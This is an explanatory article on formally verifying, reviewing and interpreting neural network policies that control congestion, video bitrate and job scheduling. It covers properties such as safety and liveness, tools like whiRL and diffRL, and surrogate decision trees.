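# Checking neural network policies in deployed systems for correctness and security

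## What a neural network policy is and why it is hard to check

A neural network policy is a neural network that acts as a controller. It takes a list of measurements, computes a decision from them, such as how fast to send data or which job to start next, and repeats this for as long as the system runs. Engineers train such policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts the network to raise the score. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers began to build them for tasks inside computer systems that hand-written rules had mostly handled, such as sharing capacity on Internet links, choosing the quality of streamed video and scheduling work in data centres. Many of these networks are tiny by today's standards, but an engineer can still learn almost nothing about what one will do by reading it, because its rules exist only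 as numbers produced by training.

### The control loop

At each step, the controller gathers an observation, which is the list of measurements available to it. The policy is the function that turns this observation into an action. The action changes the surrounding system, which then supplies the next observation. Suppose a video player has just downloaded four seconds of film. The observation includes how long the download took and how many seconds of film are in the player's buffer, and the action is the quality of the next four seconds. High quality means a bigger file and a longer download, so the player has less film in its buffer when it makes the next choice. Several such choices in a row can empty the buffer and freeze the picture, even if each one looks harmless on its own.

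After each action, the training program computes a reward, a number that measures how well things went. It then adjusts the network's weights to make actions with good consequences more likely. Because consequences can arrive late, the program also counts future rewards, multiplying each by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value. Training usually runs in a simulator instead of on the real system.

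Once training ends, engineers normally freeze the weights and install the network, and the reward is no longer used. The designers' requirements could shape the policy only through the reward and the conditions that the simulator happened to produce. They may have wanted the sender never to speed up while half its packets are going missing, but no line in the finished policy states that rule, and the policy may or may not follow it.

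### How the network computes its output

Most of these networks are feedforward, meaning that numbers pass through them in one direction, layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

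Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, illustrate this with a toy network small enough to work out by hand. (Their paper introduced whiRL, a tool for checking learned policies.) The toy has two inputs, x1 and x2, and four hidden neurons in two layers:

a = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 1)
b = ReLU(−5·x1 + x2 + 2)

c = ReLU(−2a + b + 1)
d = ReLU(3a + b − 3)

output = c − 2d

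For the input (1, 1), the first neuron gives a = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The sum for b is −5 + 1 + 2 = −2, so b = 0. In the second layer, the sum for c is −8 + 0 + 1 = −7, so c = 0, and d = 12 + 0 − 3 = 9. The output is 0 − 18 = −18.

The arithmetic is simple, but the network is hard to check because its formula changes with which neurons are on. Around (1, 1), neurons b and c are off, and the network reduces to −6·x1 − 12·x2. Around (0, 0), all four neurons are on, and it reduces to −3·x1 − 17·x2 − 3. Each pattern of neurons on and off has its own formula, and four neurons allow up to 16 patterns. Each additional neuron doubles that limit, so 48 neurons allow up to about 280 trillion patterns, although many of them may never occur.

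The weights have no fixed meaning either. Suppose b is on and rises by 1. The output falls by 1 if c and d are both on, falls by 2 if only d is on, and rises by 1 if only c is on. So an engineer can't judge whether the −5 inside b is sensible without knowing the rest of the network and the region of inputs.

### Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

Three research systems recur throughout the literature on checking such policies. The first does congestion control, the task of deciding how fast a sender should put packets onto a path that it shares with strangers. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, built Aurora to make that decision at short regular intervals. Its observation holds three statistics for each recent interval:

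- the latency gradient, which shows whether delays are growing or shrinking;
- the latency ratio, the current average delay divided by the lowest average delay seen so far on the connection;
- the sending ratio, packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, which is 1 when nothing goes missing and 2 when half the packets do.

With a history of ten intervals, Aurora's input is 30 numbers. Its output is one number that changes the sending rate. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 percent, and an output of −1 divides it by 1.025. The reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second. In emulation, which runs real network software over artificial links, it used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 megabits per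 second. It did poorly where latency was 1 millisecond. Real packet processing adds noise of about that size, and the simulator had none.

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) describes Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of each chunk of streamed video. Its inputs are the measured throughput and download time for each of the last eight chunks, the available file sizes for the next chunk, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the bitrate of the last chunk. With six bitrates available, that makes 25 numbers. The network outputs a probability for each bitrate. The simplest reward in the paper is the bitrate in megabits per second, minus 4.3 for every second the video freezes, minus the size of any jump in quality. The top bitrate tested was also 4.3 megabits per second, so one second of freezing cancels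 the reward for a chunk at the highest quality.

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepRM, the job scheduler. Its input is a kind of picture, made up of a grid showing which units of processor and memory are taken for the next 20 time steps, similar grids for the needs of ten waiting jobs, and a count of the jobs queued behind them. The network either picks one of the ten jobs or waits. If it picks a job that does not fit, the simulator moves time forward, as though the network had waited. Each unfinished job lowers the reward at every step by 1 divided by the job's length, so delaying a short job lowers the reward more than delaying a long one.

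Eliyahu and colleagues count 48 neurons in Aurora, 384 in Pensieve and 20 in DeepRM. They presume that these networks can be small because experts chose their inputs, which leaves the networks less to learn. A network that classifies photographs must first find edges and shapes in raw pixels, whereas Aurora receives ratios that already describe the state of a link. Aurora's designers chose ratios over absolute delays in milliseconds so that the policy would carry over from one link to another.

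The explanation fits Aurora well but DeepRM badly. DeepRM's designers tried a more compact description of the jobs, but it performed worse for reasons they did not fully understand. The network's 20 hidden neurons therefore take a picture made up of several thousand numbers as input, and it has 89,451 adjustable parameters. The neuron count reflects how many places the function can bend, which matters a great deal when a program tries to prove something about it, but it is a poor guide to how much a human reader would have to take in.

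The versions that Eliyahu and colleagues checked also differ from the originals. Aurora used a smooth function, the hyperbolic tangent, but their tool needed ReLU, so they retrained Aurora with that instead. They also trained variants of Pensieve and DeepRM that always give one choice instead of probabilities.

### What has run in production

Aurora's published tests took place in emulation and DeepRM's in simulation, while Pensieve's included some trials over real networks. Facebook provides the best-documented example of a move from research to a mass audience. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a week-long worldwide trial on the company's web video platform, with more than 30 million viewing sessions. Compared with the existing hand-made rule, average bitrate rose by 1.6 percent and stalls fell by 0.4 percent.

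However, those 30 million sessions ran a formula derived from a neural network, not the network itself. The team trained the network, plotted its choices and noticed that they were roughly linear. They then fitted a formula with three constants that computes a target bitrate from the predicted bandwidth and the seconds of video in the buffer. They shipped the formula because engineers could understand and verify it. In simulation, replacing the network with the formula raised the average stall rate by 0.8 percent and the 95th percentile by 8.9 percent. A linear policy trained from the start did worse than the old rule, so the team needed the network to find the formula.

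NVIDIA's engineers also replaced their neural network, in their case because it was too slow. A network card in a data centre has one or two microseconds to make a congestion decision, and their learned policy took 450. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022), Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate the policy, cutting the time to 0.9 microseconds. They ran the trees on production network cards in a 64-machine test cluster, and wrote that no learning-based congestion control was then in production anywhere, partly because of these limits on computing power.

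The picture was similar on Microsoft's cloud servers in early 2022. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) found that none of the 77 kinds of management program running on Azure's machines learned on the machine itself, though some central systems trained models elsewhere and sent out predictions. They judged that 35 percent of the programs could benefit from learning on the machine. They built three programs that did so, including one that used reinforcement learning to decide when to overclock a processor, and tested them on a single server. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) reports that "very few, if any" job schedulers based on deep reinforcement learning are used in real production, and identifies their lack of interpretability as a key hurdle.

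Google has since avoided that hurdle with a scheduling rule written in ordinary code. The rule was found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had been running across the company's data centres for over a year and was recovering 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average. The company lists being able to read, debug and predict the rule among its advantages. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) still listed computing infrastructure among the fields where AlphaEvolve can help.

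Companies don't have to publish what runs inside their systems, so the lack of a report is only weak evidence that a system has no neural network policy. Still, Facebook, NVIDIA and Google all ended up running something other than a neural network. Anyone checking a learned policy should find out early what will run in the deployed system, because a proof about the network does not by itself apply to a formula or tree that imitates it.

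### The claim of 2019

DeepRM's designers conceded in 2016 that simple hand-made rules are often easier to explain, understand and verify. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues put the point much more strongly in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019). They wrote that programmers can reduce the risk of errors in ordinary software with practices such as code reviews, refactoring and modular designs, but that "these techniques are inapplicable to DNNs" (deep neural networks). They use this claim in the introduction to motivate their own proposal, formal verification, in which a program either proves that a requirement holds for every input in a given range or produces an input that breaks it. They base the claim on the general opacity of networks and do not argue it separately for each practice.

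In a code review, a second programmer reads a change before it goes live and checks that it does what it is meant to do. This works because someone wrote each line for a purpose, which names and comments record. The −5 in the toy network has no such purpose, though Facebook's three-constant formula shows that engineers can sometimes review a stand-in for a network. Refactoring makes the structure of code clearer without changing its behaviour, so that later mistakes are easier to see and repairs are less risky. Modular design divides a program into parts with stated duties, so that people can test each part alone and a fault in one part has less effect on the others. In a conventional scheduler, for example, one short function checks whether a job fits into the free memory. Nobody assigned that check to any of DeepRM's 20 neurons. Whether engineers can impose such divisions on a network is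 a separate question from whether training produces them.

Kazak and colleagues point out that neural networks have one advantage over ordinary code. A network consists of a fixed number of simple arithmetic steps, so a program can in principle always determine whether any input in a given range breaks a requirement. This is often impossible for hand-written software. But in the worst case, the time the check takes doubles with every added neuron.

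Kazak and colleagues say that opacity makes it hard to reason about "correctness and security", which require different evidence. Correctness concerns how a policy behaves when nobody is interfering, even in unusual conditions, such as when a radio link drops packets at random or many other senders suddenly appear. Security concerns behaviour under deliberate interference. For example, a person who controls a router on Aurora's path can delay or discard chosen packets, and so control part of the observation. If only a rare combination of measurements leads to a bad decision, an engineer concerned with correctness may reasonably ask how often that combination occurs. Its rarity is not reassuring when there is an attacker, who will look for it. The requirements that Kazak and colleagues tested on Pensieve, DeepRM and Custard, an earlier version of Aurora, all describe ordinary working conditions,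 such as a fast connection or a full cluster.

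## Stating what the policy must do

A verifier can only check a requirement that someone has written as a formula over the policy's inputs and outputs. For a learned policy, that person has no list of correct outputs to work from. In image classification, people can label a photograph as a stop sign and require the same label for every slightly altered copy. But nobody can say which bitrate is correct for a viewer with 11 seconds of film in the buffer and a connection that has just slowed down, because the best choice depends on what the connection does next. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that engineers train the policy because they don't know the best action beforehand.

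Engineers can still write useful requirements by choosing situations so extreme that the right action is obvious, or by comparing two decisions by the same policy without saying which action is right.

### From a sentence to a formula

One example of a requirement is that Aurora should slow down if at least half of its packets are being lost. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote a version of this for links with shallow buffers, where a router has little room to queue packets and drops them instead. Delay stays close to its minimum on such a link, so loss is the only sign of congestion.

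Each phrase becomes a condition on a number. "At least half missing" means a sending ratio of 2 or more. "Delay close to its minimum" becomes a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01 and a latency gradient between −0.01 and 0.01. Aurora's observation covers ten intervals, and the conditions must hold in all of them. "Slow down" means a negative output. With g for the gradients, r for the latency ratios, q for the sending ratios and N(x) for the network's output, the property is:

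for every x with −0.01 ≤ gᵢ ≤ 0.01, 1.00 ≤ rᵢ ≤ 1.01 and qᵢ ≥ 2 (i = 1, …, 10): N(x) < 0

A verifier searches for counterexamples, so the engineer gives it the same input conditions with the opposite output condition, N(x) ≥ 0. If no input satisfies them all, the property holds. In VNN-LIB, a widely used language for such queries, the file would contain 51 lines like these (X0 is the first gradient, X20 the first sending ratio and Y0 the output):

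```
(assert (>= X0 -0.01))
(assert (<= X0 0.01))
(assert (>= X20 2.0))
(assert (>= Y0 0.0))
```

The formula is weaker than the sentence in two ways. It does not cover heavy loss on links with deep buffers, where delay rises too. It also constrains only the direction of the rate change, not its size. Outputs of −1 and −0.01 both satisfy the property, but under Aurora's rate rule, an output of −1 at every decision halves the sending rate in 29 decisions, while an output of −0.01 takes about 2,800. An engineer who wants a substantial reduction has to specify it, for instance by requiring an output below −0.5.

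### Safety, liveness and bounded liveness

Many requirements concern a whole run of decisions. To state them, an engineer needs a condition I(x) that marks the possible starting observations and a transition relation T(x, x′) that says which observation x′ can follow x. Following Kazak and colleagues, Eliyahu and colleagues define a violation as a sequence x₁, …, x_k that begins in I, obeys T at every step and meets one further condition:

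- **Safety** (something bad never happens): B(xᵢ) is true for at least one i, where B marks the bad observations.
- **Liveness** (something good eventually happens): G(xᵢ) is false for every i, where G marks the good observations, and x_k equals an earlier observation. The system can then go round the same loop forever.
- **Bounded liveness** (something good happens by a deadline): G(xᵢ) is false for every i from some chosen step l up to k. No loop is necessary.

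Eliyahu and colleagues wrote four properties for Aurora. Each allows any starting observation and applies when every latency gradient is in [−0.01, 0.01] and every latency ratio is in [1.00, 1.01].

| | Requirement | Type | Sending ratios | Output that counts against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On an excellent link, do not stay at the current rate forever | Liveness | All equal to 1 | 0 |
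| 2 | On an excellent link, eventually speed up | Liveness | All equal to 1 | 0 or negative |
| 3 | Under heavy loss, slow down | Safety | All at least 2 | 0 or positive |
| 4 | Under heavy loss, eventually slow down | Liveness | All at least 2 | 0 or positive |

Any policy that satisfies property 2 also satisfies property 1, and any policy that satisfies property 3 also satisfies property 4. The weaker properties, 1 and 4, are useful for judging how serious a failure is. A policy that breaks property 3 but satisfies property 4 may hesitate under heavy loss, but it does not keep up its rate forever. Liveness requires only one good step in each loop, so a sender that repeatedly speeds up once and then slows down nine times satisfies property 2 even though its rate falls.

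Pensieve needs bounded liveness because one of its inputs, the number of chunks left, falls at every step, so no observation repeats and no loop can form. One of its two properties is that Pensieve must not keep choosing the lowest quality when the buffer holds at least four seconds of video and each four-second chunk downloads in less than four seconds. The other is that it must not keep choosing qualities above the lowest when the buffer holds only one chunk and downloads are slow.

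Sometimes a liveness question can be answered by checking a single decision. Kazak and colleagues asked whether Custard, the earlier version of Aurora, could get stuck at a low rate when it had a link to itself. They looked for a history in which the sending rate never changed, every packet arrived, latency was constant and the neural network chose to keep its rate. On a link with spare capacity, the next observation would be identical, so the neural network would make the same choice again, in a loop one step long.

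DeepRM's properties are all safety properties. When half the processor and memory are free and five small jobs are waiting, DeepRM must start one of them. When all the processor and memory are free and one large job is waiting, it must start that job. When no processor or memory is free, it must wait, whether the five jobs in the queue are small or large. Training never discouraged DeepRM from choosing a job in this last case, because its simulator treats that choice as waiting. A violation would be harmless in a cluster that follows the same rule, but it could matter in one that doesn't. Whoever writes the property therefore has to know what the surrounding program does with the policy's output.

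### Comparing two decisions

Zangooei and colleagues wanted requirements that apply outside the extreme cases. Their tool, diffRL, compares the policy's action on an observation x with its action on a shifted observation x + s. Each shift sᵢ has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, X is the operating range, π is the policy, f measures the change in action and d is the largest change allowed:

for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

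**Robustness** means that small changes in the measurements never cause a large change in the action. Every input may move by up to ε in either direction, so lᵢ = −ε and uᵢ = ε. The size of the change is f(y, z) = |y − z|. Substituting these gives:

|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d

**Monotonicity** means that the action moves in the expected direction when one input rises. For example, higher measured throughput should not lead to a lower bitrate. Only the throughput input may move, from 0 up to ε, and all other shifts are zero. The formula has to limit falls in the action, so f(y, z) = y − z, which gives:

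π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d

The sign is easy to get wrong. The paper's general definition uses z − y for an increasing policy, which limits rises instead of falls, although its concrete checks on Pensieve and Aurora use the right direction. A verifier would check the reversed formula without detecting the mistake.

Other expectations take the same form. CMARS, a policy that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, should not give a group more capacity when demand from other groups rises, or less capacity when the group's own signal gets worse. Engineers can also shift several inputs at once, or compare the policy with a trusted older one to find where the two disagree most.

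Such properties need two copies of the network in one query. VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users merged the copies into a single file, which differed from the file the deployed system runs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version in which a query can declare the same network twice.

Zangooei and colleagues call properties like these symbolic, because neither the observation nor the action has a fixed value. They contrast these with point properties, for which a person picks an observation and states the right action there. In their example, the person picks the point (0.8, 1.9), and the tool checks that the action stays the same when either input moves by up to 0.1. The symbolic version covers the whole operating range, from 0.3 to 1.5 on one input and from 1.0 to 3.5 on the other, which is 75 times the area. The gap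 grows quickly with more inputs. If each point covered a tenth of the range of each of Pensieve's 25 inputs, a person would need 10²⁵ points to cover the full input space.

They count the properties of Eliyahu and colleagues as point properties. That label does not quite fit Aurora's property 3, which covers every loss rate from one half upwards but holds both delay measures close to a single value. Symbolic properties also have a drawback, because they never specify which action is right.

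### A policy that always does the same thing

A network that picks the same bitrate regardless of what it observes satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property of this kind, because π(x) and π(x + s) are always equal. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the properties as safety checks for policies that already earn good rewards in training. That condition excludes a policy that never reacts to anything, but a policy can meet it and still stop reacting in conditions that were rare in training, where engineers most need the check.

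A more reliable remedy is to add requirements that no constant policy can meet, such as Aurora's properties 2 and 3 combined. A sender that always speeds up breaks property 3, one that always slows down breaks property 2, and one that never changes its rate breaks both.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists 11 requirements for programs that control a hot-rolling mill, which presses metal thinner in repeated passes. Some are "responsiveness" requirements, which require the program to give different outputs for at least two inputs. The list had no liveness requirement, and one provably safe program stalled because it kept requesting reductions of less than 1 millimetre, which the system treats as doing nothing. The paper suggests requiring the program to request at least 1 millimetre whenever at least 1 millimetre of reduction remains and the mill allows a 1-millimetre pass,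 which would have caught the problem.

### Choosing constants and ranges

Eliyahu and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary". On a path with a minimum delay of 50 milliseconds, a latency ratio of 1.01 allows half a millisecond of extra delay, so the millisecond or so of noise from packet processing could push a healthy connection outside the range.

Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, measured how often such conditions occur in records of established hand-written algorithms at work. Between 0.1 and 9 percent of observations met the input conditions in the properties for Pensieve and Aurora. None met the conditions in the properties used in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers. The low share is partly deliberate, since Eliyahu and colleagues chose extreme cases in which the right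 action was clear. However, a proof about those cases does not cover the other inputs a policy receives in normal operation.

In the same records, BBR and Cubic, two widely used congestion-control algorithms, behaved as the Aurora properties require in only 29 to 43 percent of the observations that met the properties' conditions. To make the comparison, Chaudhary and colleagues had to replace "eventually" with "at every decision", which is stricter than the original liveness properties. The result therefore does not show that either the properties or the algorithms are wrong, but it is a good reason to test a new requirement on the records of a trusted system before treating a violation as a fault in the policy.

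The tolerance d needs the same care. For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and d to three bitrate levels. Their formula allows a drop of exactly three levels, but their verifier queries count such a drop as a violation. Even under this stricter reading, a policy may respond to slightly better throughput by dropping two levels, from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second. With a tolerance of several levels, a guarantee about small rises in throughput also doesn't extend to large ones, because each small rise could lower the bitrate. It does extend when d = 0, since if no rise of 0.01 lowers the bitrate, no larger rise within the range does either.

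If a range is too wide, the verifier may report a violation on an input that can never occur. Kazak and colleagues, for example, let Custard's sending rate go up to 10⁹ megabits per second, far beyond any ordinary link. A successful proof over such a range is still useful, because it covers the realistic inputs too. Zangooei and colleagues suggest tightening the ranges to exclude impossible inputs, as well as merely uncommon ones. Repeated often enough, this can make almost any policy pass, so each exclusion needs a stated reason.

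Coverage percentages can also mislead. Zangooei and colleagues checked a version of Aurora with nine inputs over the middle 70 percent of each input's range, which is only about 4 percent of the full operating range by volume (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). This excluded both ends of every range, including the heaviest losses and longest delays. All three properties held in the smaller region and failed in the full one.

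### Inputs that depend on each other

Setting a separate range for each input treats the inputs as independent, but often they are not. For each recent chunk in Pensieve's observation, throughput multiplied by download time must equal the chunk's size. If the ranges allow a throughput of 4 megabits per second and a download time of 40 seconds for the same chunk, that chunk would have to be 160 megabits, about nine times the size of four seconds of video at the highest bitrate.

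Adding the equation throughput × download time = chunk size to the query would fix this, but the verifier that Kazak and colleagues used in 2019 accepted only linear constraints, which cannot multiply one variable by another. They instead fixed the download times to particular values, leaving throughput as the only unknown, and limited throughput to a realistic range for those values. They did this for 160 sets of download times per property, and each query took about 40 seconds.

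Checking only chosen download times found many violations, but it could not prove either property because the times between those values remained unchecked. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues still avoided the equation linking the inputs by fixing one of them. The VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar allows one variable to be multiplied by another, so an engineer can now write that equation in a standard form, but checking it still requires a verifier that supports it.

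### Generating requirements automatically

Writing requirements by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to derive them from data. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree on inputs with known correct outputs. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a box of inputs. For a classification task, the required output for that box is the most common label among its examples. For a numerical task, the output must be within one standard deviation of the examples' average.

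The AutoSpec evaluation compared the generated rules with human-written rules for predicting a radio link's throughput from its last four values. The human rules covered few cases but were right in 90 percent of them, while AutoSpec's covered nearly all cases and were right in 72 percent. That accuracy may be acceptable for a forecast, but a verifier checks that a requirement holds for every input in the box. Even a perfect predictor would have violated AutoSpec's requirements on 28 percent of the test data.

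AutoSpec also attaches a statistical guarantee to each requirement. Given N independent examples from the same conditions as the deployed system, with probability 1 − δ the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus √(ln(1/δ) / 2N). For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points. But this accuracy counts every example outside the requirement's box as correct, so a requirement whose box holds 1 percent of the data scores at least 99 percent even if it is wrong about every example inside. On a task with 4,096 inputs, every AutoSpec requirement passed the test based on this guarantee, although the set as a whole was right only 43 percent of the time. The proof also assumes that the requirement was fixed before the examples were seen, whereas AutoSpec builds it from them.

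A learned policy comes with no list of correct outputs, so Chaudhary and colleagues derived requirements from older algorithms. Their tool, SpecTRA, divides the inputs into small regions and keeps those where two trusted algorithms between them leave at least one action unused. It then merges neighbouring regions into boxes and forbids the actions that neither algorithm took there. One of its 30 requirements for Pensieve is that the policy must choose one of the two lowest bitrates when the buffer holds four to five seconds of video and recent chunks were slow to arrive.

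This assumes that the older algorithms are right wherever they agree. Engineers train a network hoping it will outperform those algorithms, so a violation may be a fault or an improvement. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their requirements as guidance rather than strict rules.

SpecTRA produced a single requirement for Aurora, whose conditions fit 96 to 100 percent of the observations from the Aurora models tested. However, it requires only that the change in sending rate is not exactly zero. A network whose output is a decimal number will rarely produce exactly zero anyway, so the requirement rules out almost nothing.

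Others look inside the network for a specification. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) propose using patterns of active and inactive neurons, because regions drawn around known inputs were too small to include new test inputs. A pattern taken from one network does not carry over after retraining, so it is a poor acceptance test for new versions. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that future work could look for inputs that consistently push the policy's action in one direction on real data, and use them as candidates for monotonicity properties. A person would still have to confirm that the direction is right, since a consistently wrong policy would also produce consistent candidates.

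In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) automatically translate requirements from ordinary language into queries for a verifier, so engineers do not have to write constraints on raw inputs by hand. People still have to choose the requirements and check that each query matches what they meant, including the direction of each inequality and the constants that stand in for words such as "slow" and "nearly empty".

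## Can a policy be code-reviewed?

Code review helps a team find defects and learn how the code works, and it makes someone responsible for letting a change go live. When Bacchelli and Bird studied reviews at Microsoft in 2013, programmers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects. In practice the reviews found fewer defects than people expected, and did more to spread knowledge and suggest other solutions. A reviewer who has only a policy's weights can do almost none of this, so the 2019 claim that code review is inapplicable is right about the weights. But people write the reward function, input code, simulator and requirements, and other people can review those.

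### Reading what surrounds the network

Retraining DeepRM can change any of its 89,451 parameters. A diff of the old and new weight files would list thousands of changed numbers without showing which decisions had changed. Reviewers can learn more by running both versions on the same recorded observations and reading the cases where they choose different actions.

The reviewer can also read the changes to the files that produced the new version. However, approving those files isn't the same as approving the network, because training involves chance and two runs from identical files can produce different policies. The approval has to name a specific weight file and its test results.

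The code that builds the observation is worth reading closely, as DeepRM shows. Many different numbers in its input grid can mark a unit of processor or memory as taken, and the choice among them serves only to display the schedule on a screen. Kazak and colleagues found that certain of these values can trigger bad decisions even if every other input stays the same. They did not estimate how often such values occur in normal operation, so the practical effect is unknown.

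A reviewer of the input code could have asked why a scheduler needs display values. One fix is to write 1 for a taken unit and 0 for a free one, then retrain. Another is to add a requirement that two observations showing the same units in use must lead to the same action.

Pensieve can have the opposite fault. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021) let the file sizes of the next chunk vary freely in two situations. The policy's decision never changed, even when the file for 750 kilobits per second was as large as the one for 4,300. Reading the input code would not reveal this, because the code supplies the sizes correctly.

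Some evidence from practitioners suggests that input code is a good place to look. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four academic researchers who maintain neural networks. Bad input data and inconsistent preprocessing were among the most common causes of failure the interviewees described, and some checked the dimensions of their data by hand at several stages. The sample is very small, but ordinary code review can catch problems of this kind.

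### Reading the reward

Eliyahu and colleagues found cases in which Pensieve downloaded videos of 12 to 36 seconds at the lowest quality, although its inputs indicated that the connection could carry more. Only the first chunk, which they assumed was already downloaded, had a higher quality. They found no case, for videos of these lengths, in which Pensieve kept choosing higher qualities when the connection was slow and the buffer nearly empty. They speculate that the reward's heavy penalty for freezing explains the difference.

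The reward formula makes this plausible. Moving from 300 to 750 kilobits per second adds 0.45 points per chunk, and each second of freezing subtracts 4.3. One second of freezing therefore cancels the gain from nearly ten chunks, or about 38 seconds of better video.

But excessive caution also lowers the reward under the same formula. On a link that can easily carry 4,300 kilobits per second, a policy that stays at 300 earns 4 points less than it could on every chunk. A policy that maximised this reward would not do that, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Training may have ended too early, or the simulator may have included too few fast connections.

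Eliyahu and colleagues also checked both Pensieve and Aurora repeatedly during training. The properties that held at the end had appeared very early, and Aurora's other properties did not hold at any point in its seven training episodes. The researchers suggest that policies learn some lessons quickly from large penalties but never learn others. Retraining Pensieve with a smaller penalty, or a larger reward for using the available capacity, and checking the property again would test this directly. They propose the larger reward but did not report trying it.

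### Reviewing the requirements

Requirements can contain mistakes too. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents another tool for verifying learned policies, reports that Eliyahu and colleagues had encoded one of their Aurora properties incorrectly. They confirmed the mistake.

The paper contains another error that a careful reader can find by hand. To check three consecutive decisions by the toy network, it places three copies of the network side by side. The first copy reads x1 and x2, the second reads x3 and x4, and the third reads x5 and x6. Each input may change by at most one half per step, so the formula should compare x1 with x3 and x2 with x4. The printed formula instead compares each input with the next in the list, such as x1 with x2, which belong to the same step. A verifier would accept this formula but check the wrong property.

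A requirement can also match its author's intent and still be too strict. One property requires that Pensieve not keep choosing the lowest quality when at least four seconds of video are in the buffer and each chunk downloads in less than four seconds. Suppose each chunk at the lowest quality, 300 kilobits per second, takes 3.9 seconds to download. The chunk contains 1.2 megabits, so the link carries about 0.31 megabits per second. A chunk at the next quality would contain 3 megabits and take nearly ten seconds, so with four seconds in the buffer, the picture would freeze for almost six. Staying at the lowest quality is correct here, but it violates the property. Eliyahu and colleagues judged that higher quality was possible in the counterexamples they found, but anyone reusing the property should tighten the limit on download time.

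### Drawing a map of the decisions

If a network has few inputs, a reviewer can also inspect plots of its decisions. Dethise and colleagues mapped Pensieve's decisions with throughput on one axis and the seconds of video in the buffer on the other. They fixed all other inputs, mostly at average values. Within each area of the map, the same neurons are active and the network reduces to a single linear formula, so they could calculate the borders between decisions exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

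One map shows the policy's choices when the previous bitrate was 300 kilobits per second, and another shows them when it was 750. The policy repeats its previous choice in a band between the regions where it always picks 300 or always picks 750, which prevents the quality from flickering. With six seconds in the buffer and throughput below 1,250 kilobits per second, it always picks 300, which lets the buffer fill. A video engineer can use these maps to judge whether the behaviour is sensible, much as a reviewer would judge a rule in code.

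Each map varies two of Pensieve's 25 inputs and holds the other 23 fixed. There are 300 possible pairs, and each pair needs a separate map for every setting of the other inputs, so nobody can inspect them all. A map is most useful when an engineer already suspects a problem in a particular region of the input space.

People can also turn patterns they notice into formal checks. Earlier researchers had observed, on a limited set of recordings, that Pensieve rarely chose 1,200 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues proved that 1,200 is never the most probable choice when measured throughput was 1,200 for the last four chunks, whatever the other inputs are. The original Pensieve picks at random according to its probabilities, so it may still choose 1,200 occasionally. It is less clear whether this is a defect, because choosing 1,200 at that throughput leaves no spare capacity, and a cautious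 engineer might also choose less. The proof does not cover a throughput of 1,500, where avoiding 1,200 would be harder to defend.

### Fitting a readable surrogate

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates the policy. Most work on networking policies uses decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions such as "is the buffer below six seconds?" A common way to build one goes as follows:

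1. Run the policy in its simulator and record each observation together with the action chosen.
2. Fit a tree to these records. The fitting program looks for the question that best separates observations with different actions, splits the records by the answer, and repeats this within each group.
3. Let the tree control the simulator. Record the observations it meets, ask the original policy what it would have done in each, add these answers to the records, and fit a new tree.
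4. Remove branches that contribute little, and measure how often the tree and the policy agree on records that the fitting program never used.

The third step matters because small mistakes change which situations the tree encounters later. A tree that picks slightly higher bitrates than Pensieve will empty the buffer more often and reach situations that are rare in Pensieve's own records. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, includes this step and also gives more weight to observations where a bad action would greatly reduce future reward. The tree then uses fewer of its tests on situations where every action is about equally good.

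*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) introduced Metis, a tool that applies surrogate trees to networking policies. A later tool, Trustee, builds on Metis and is designed to balance how closely a tree matches the network's decisions, how small it is, and how little it varies between runs. Trustee also produces a report to help engineers spot a model that has learned the wrong patterns from its data.

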